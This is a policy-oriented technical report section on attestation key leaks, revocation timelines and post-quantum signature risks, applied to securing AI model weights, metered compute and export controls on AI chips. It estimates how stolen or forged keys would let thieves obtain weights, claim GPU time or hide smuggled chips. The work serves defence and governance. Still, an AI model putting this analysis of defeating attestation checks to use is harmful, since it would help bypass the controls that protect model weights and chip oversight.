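Android phones provide the longest public record of attestation keys leaking and Google revoking them. Banking and other apps use attestation to check that a phone's system is unmodified. Manufacturers gave the same attestation key to a large batch of phones so that the key wouldn't identify anyone. Some manufacturers failed to protect these keys, and people who modify their phones now trade copies online.

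Google finds leaked keys by analysing attestation data, searching social media and other public sites, and taking reports from researchers. It usually revokes a leaked key within several days of finding it, according to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* cites community reports that widely traded keys last from days to a couple of weeks. Both figures describe keys that Google noticed, so a thief who uses a key rarely and never shares it may be able to use it for far longer, though A-SIT Plus is sceptical of sellers who advertise keys that will work for months or years.

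Revoking a shared key makes every uncompromised phone in the batch fail attestation too. Google therefore considers how many phones would be affected, and usually delays revocation if those phones can securely get new keys first. AI chip makers mostly avoid this problem by giving each chip its own key.

Google's longer-term answer was to stop installing private attestation keys at the factory. In the replacement system, described in *Upgrading Android Attestation* (Bires, 2022), each phone generates its own identity key pair, and the factory copies only the public half and sends it to Google. When the phone first goes online, it creates fresh attestation keys and signs a request for certificates with its identity key. Google checks the request and issues certificates that last up to two months. To preserve privacy, the server that recognises the phone never sees the attestation keys.

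If a flaw exposes a phone's attestation keys, Google can withhold new certificates until the phone is running patched software, then resume issuing them, so the owner doesn't need a new phone. Even if nobody detects the theft, a stolen key stops working within about two months.

The change has been slow. In March 2022 Google planned to require it from Android 13, but support was still optional in Android 15, and only phones that launch with Android 16 have to rely on it entirely. Older phones can't switch. When Google moved to a new root certificate in early 2026, phones with factory keys stayed on the old one. Bayton, a guide to managing Android devices, advises verifiers to keep both roots because those phones will use the old one indefinitely.

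GPU makers could adopt the same arrangement, which would be a clear improvement on a certificate chain that expires in 9999. A stolen attestation key would soon expire. A thief with a stolen identity key could still request new certificates, but the issuer would then see two sets of requests for one chip. A cluster without an internet connection would need a local issuer, which the laboratory could run alongside its own certificate authority.

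| Response | Real case | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revoke one key | Android | Usually several days after discovery |
| Stop admitting new nodes | Secret | 3 days after the warning, 56 after public disclosure |
| Release fixed firmware | SGX, six manufacturers | 25 to 125 days to cover half of a manufacturer's products |
| Reject the old version | Intel, after ÆPIC Leak | 112 days after disclosure, longer for some machines |
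| Move to a new root certificate | Android phones with remotely issued keys | 68 days from first use to the final date |
| Stop using factory keys | Android | Still under way after almost four years |

This table has no remedy for some thefts. Requiring newer firmware doesn't help against TEE.fail or the software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan, so the verifier has to either accept only processors on a list of those in places it trusts or stop accepting the product.

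### How the harm grows

The harm from a delay in dealing with a stolen key depends on what the key unlocks. One stolen key is enough to obtain model weights, because the thief has to present forged evidence only once and the laboratory can't take back the decryption key after releasing it.

The risk therefore rises with the number of nodes that are allowed to request the weights. If a thief has a probability *p* of extracting the key from any one server in a year, independently of the others, the chance of losing the model is

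1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

for *n* servers. With *p* at 0.1%, that is 71% for all 1,250 servers and 4.9% for 50. Real attackers would look for the weakest server, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a laboratory gains more by releasing its best model to fewer nodes than by revoking keys faster.

Metered use is more forgiving. Suppose a thief poses as licensed servers in order to claim computing time. The loss is

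*k* × *g* × *s* × *t*,

where *k* is the number of stolen identities, *g* the GPUs that each one covers, *s* the sessions that each may hold at once, and *t* the time until someone notices. Five identities with eight GPUs each, limited to one session and found after 30 days, cost

5 × 8 × 1 × 720 hours = 28,800 GPU-hours.

That is 0.4% of what the cluster in the running example can do in a month. Finding the theft after a week would cut the loss to 6,720 GPU-hours. The session limit matters even more. If each identity could hold 100 sessions, the thief would get 2.88 million GPU-hours, about enough to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

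A smuggler has to pay for each chip, provided that the government keeps a register and expects every chip on it to answer. One copied key can answer for only one GPU, so hiding 10,000 missing GPUs takes 10,000 keys. If the fixed cost of an attack is *F* and the cost per chip is *c*, the total for *N* chips is

*F* + *N* × *c*.

In an invented example, physically extracting keys costs $2,000 a chip in labour and ruined hardware, or $20 million for 10,000 chips. If someone then finds a firmware flaw that costs $1 million to turn into a working tool and $10 a chip to use, the total falls to $1.1 million, or $110 a chip. If smugglers share the tool across 450,000 chips, it falls to about $12 a chip. A check that is expensive to defeat chip by chip can thus suddenly become nearly worthless. The government can then require patched firmware, but keys that smugglers have already copied will keep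 working unless the patch changes them.

### When the signature algorithm fails

An attacker who breaks the signature algorithm can calculate a private key from its public key, without access to the chip that holds it. With a laboratory's list of enrolled public keys, they could impersonate every node on it. Revoking the keys wouldn't help, because replacement keys for the same algorithm would be just as weak.

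This possibility became less remote in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies don't consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public, and say they don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years early.

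The companies haven't named the affected algorithms, said whether these are used for signatures, encryption or both, or disclosed their methods. Neither they nor the US government has disclosed whether the flaws weaken the algorithms or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). The strongest public hint comes from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who says the company was briefed. He advises assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). That assumption is sensible for planning, but it doesn't confirm that anyone can forge a signature.

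The hint matters because attestation commonly uses elliptic-curve signatures. Shen and Qin describe AMD's VCEK as an elliptic-curve key pair, and Google's new Android root is also one.

Some of the risk is urgent even if a practical break is years away. When a key service sends a model's decryption key to a node, an eavesdropper can record the encrypted message and decrypt it once the key-exchange algorithm is broken. The laboratory can fix this in software by switching to a post-quantum key exchange. Forged signatures on evidence are a less immediate risk because they only work if the verifier still accepts the broken algorithm. But the hardware that makes and checks signatures stays in use for years, so it may still depend on that algorithm when the break comes.

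Ounsworth (2025), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, calls the resulting problem "Trust-Now-Forge-Later". When a chip starts, its unchangeable start-up code checks the first firmware against a public key, or a hash of one, that the maker fixed during manufacture. If the signature algorithm fails, an attacker can sign malicious firmware as the maker, and the chip will run it. An update doesn't solve this, because the start-up code will still accept forgeries. The licence-checking blocks that Petrie proposed would have the same weakness.

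Devices that derive their keys from a secret seed may be able to recover partly. A hash function can turn the same seed into a post-quantum key pair, if new firmware supports it and the laboratory certifies the new key on its own premises. DICE suits this better than AMD's version-bound scheme, because a forged firmware signature would be enough to obtain the secret from an AMD chip but not from a DICE device.

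The US National Security Agency (NSA) issued an advisory on 2 December that covers this kind of hardware. In it, the agency tells operators of national security systems to list their public-key algorithms and identify equipment they can't patch, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. In conference slides from March, Stern (2026) recommends ensuring new hardware can at least be upgraded to full quantum resistance, which probably requires a quantum-resistant signature in the root of trust.

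LMS and XMSS signatures rely only on hash functions, which cryptographers understand well, but each private key can sign only a limited number of times and must never reuse its internal state. They suit a manufacturer that signs a few firmware releases a year, but are a poor fit for a chip that signs evidence several times a day and could lose track of that state after a power failure. ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, has neither restriction and is the natural choice for signing evidence.

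In November Anthropic shared a new attack on some of the lattice problems that underlie ML-DSA, which the company says is unrelated to the undisclosed weaknesses. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that using the attack against the current standard would take a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than older attacks, which are themselves far out of reach. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest version. The group expects the attack to improve, and recommends using the highest security level, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly. A root of trust could combine schemes by requiring both an LMS and an ML-DSA signature on its firmware, so that an attacker would have to break both.

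Hardware support for post-quantum signatures is partial. Infineon's SLB 9672, a TPM introduced in 2022, checks its own firmware updates with XMSS, a post-quantum scheme, but its endorsement and attestation keys still use RSA or elliptic curves. An attacker with a quantum computer able to break those keys could therefore forge its evidence. Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA designed to be built into processors and GPUs, added ML-DSA, another post-quantum scheme, in version 2.0. Google plans an ML-DSA root for Android but hasn't given a date. A laboratory ordering servers to last five years should check, for each CPU, GPU and TPM, both whether the start-up code verifies firmware with a post-quantum signature and whether the chip can sign evidence with one.
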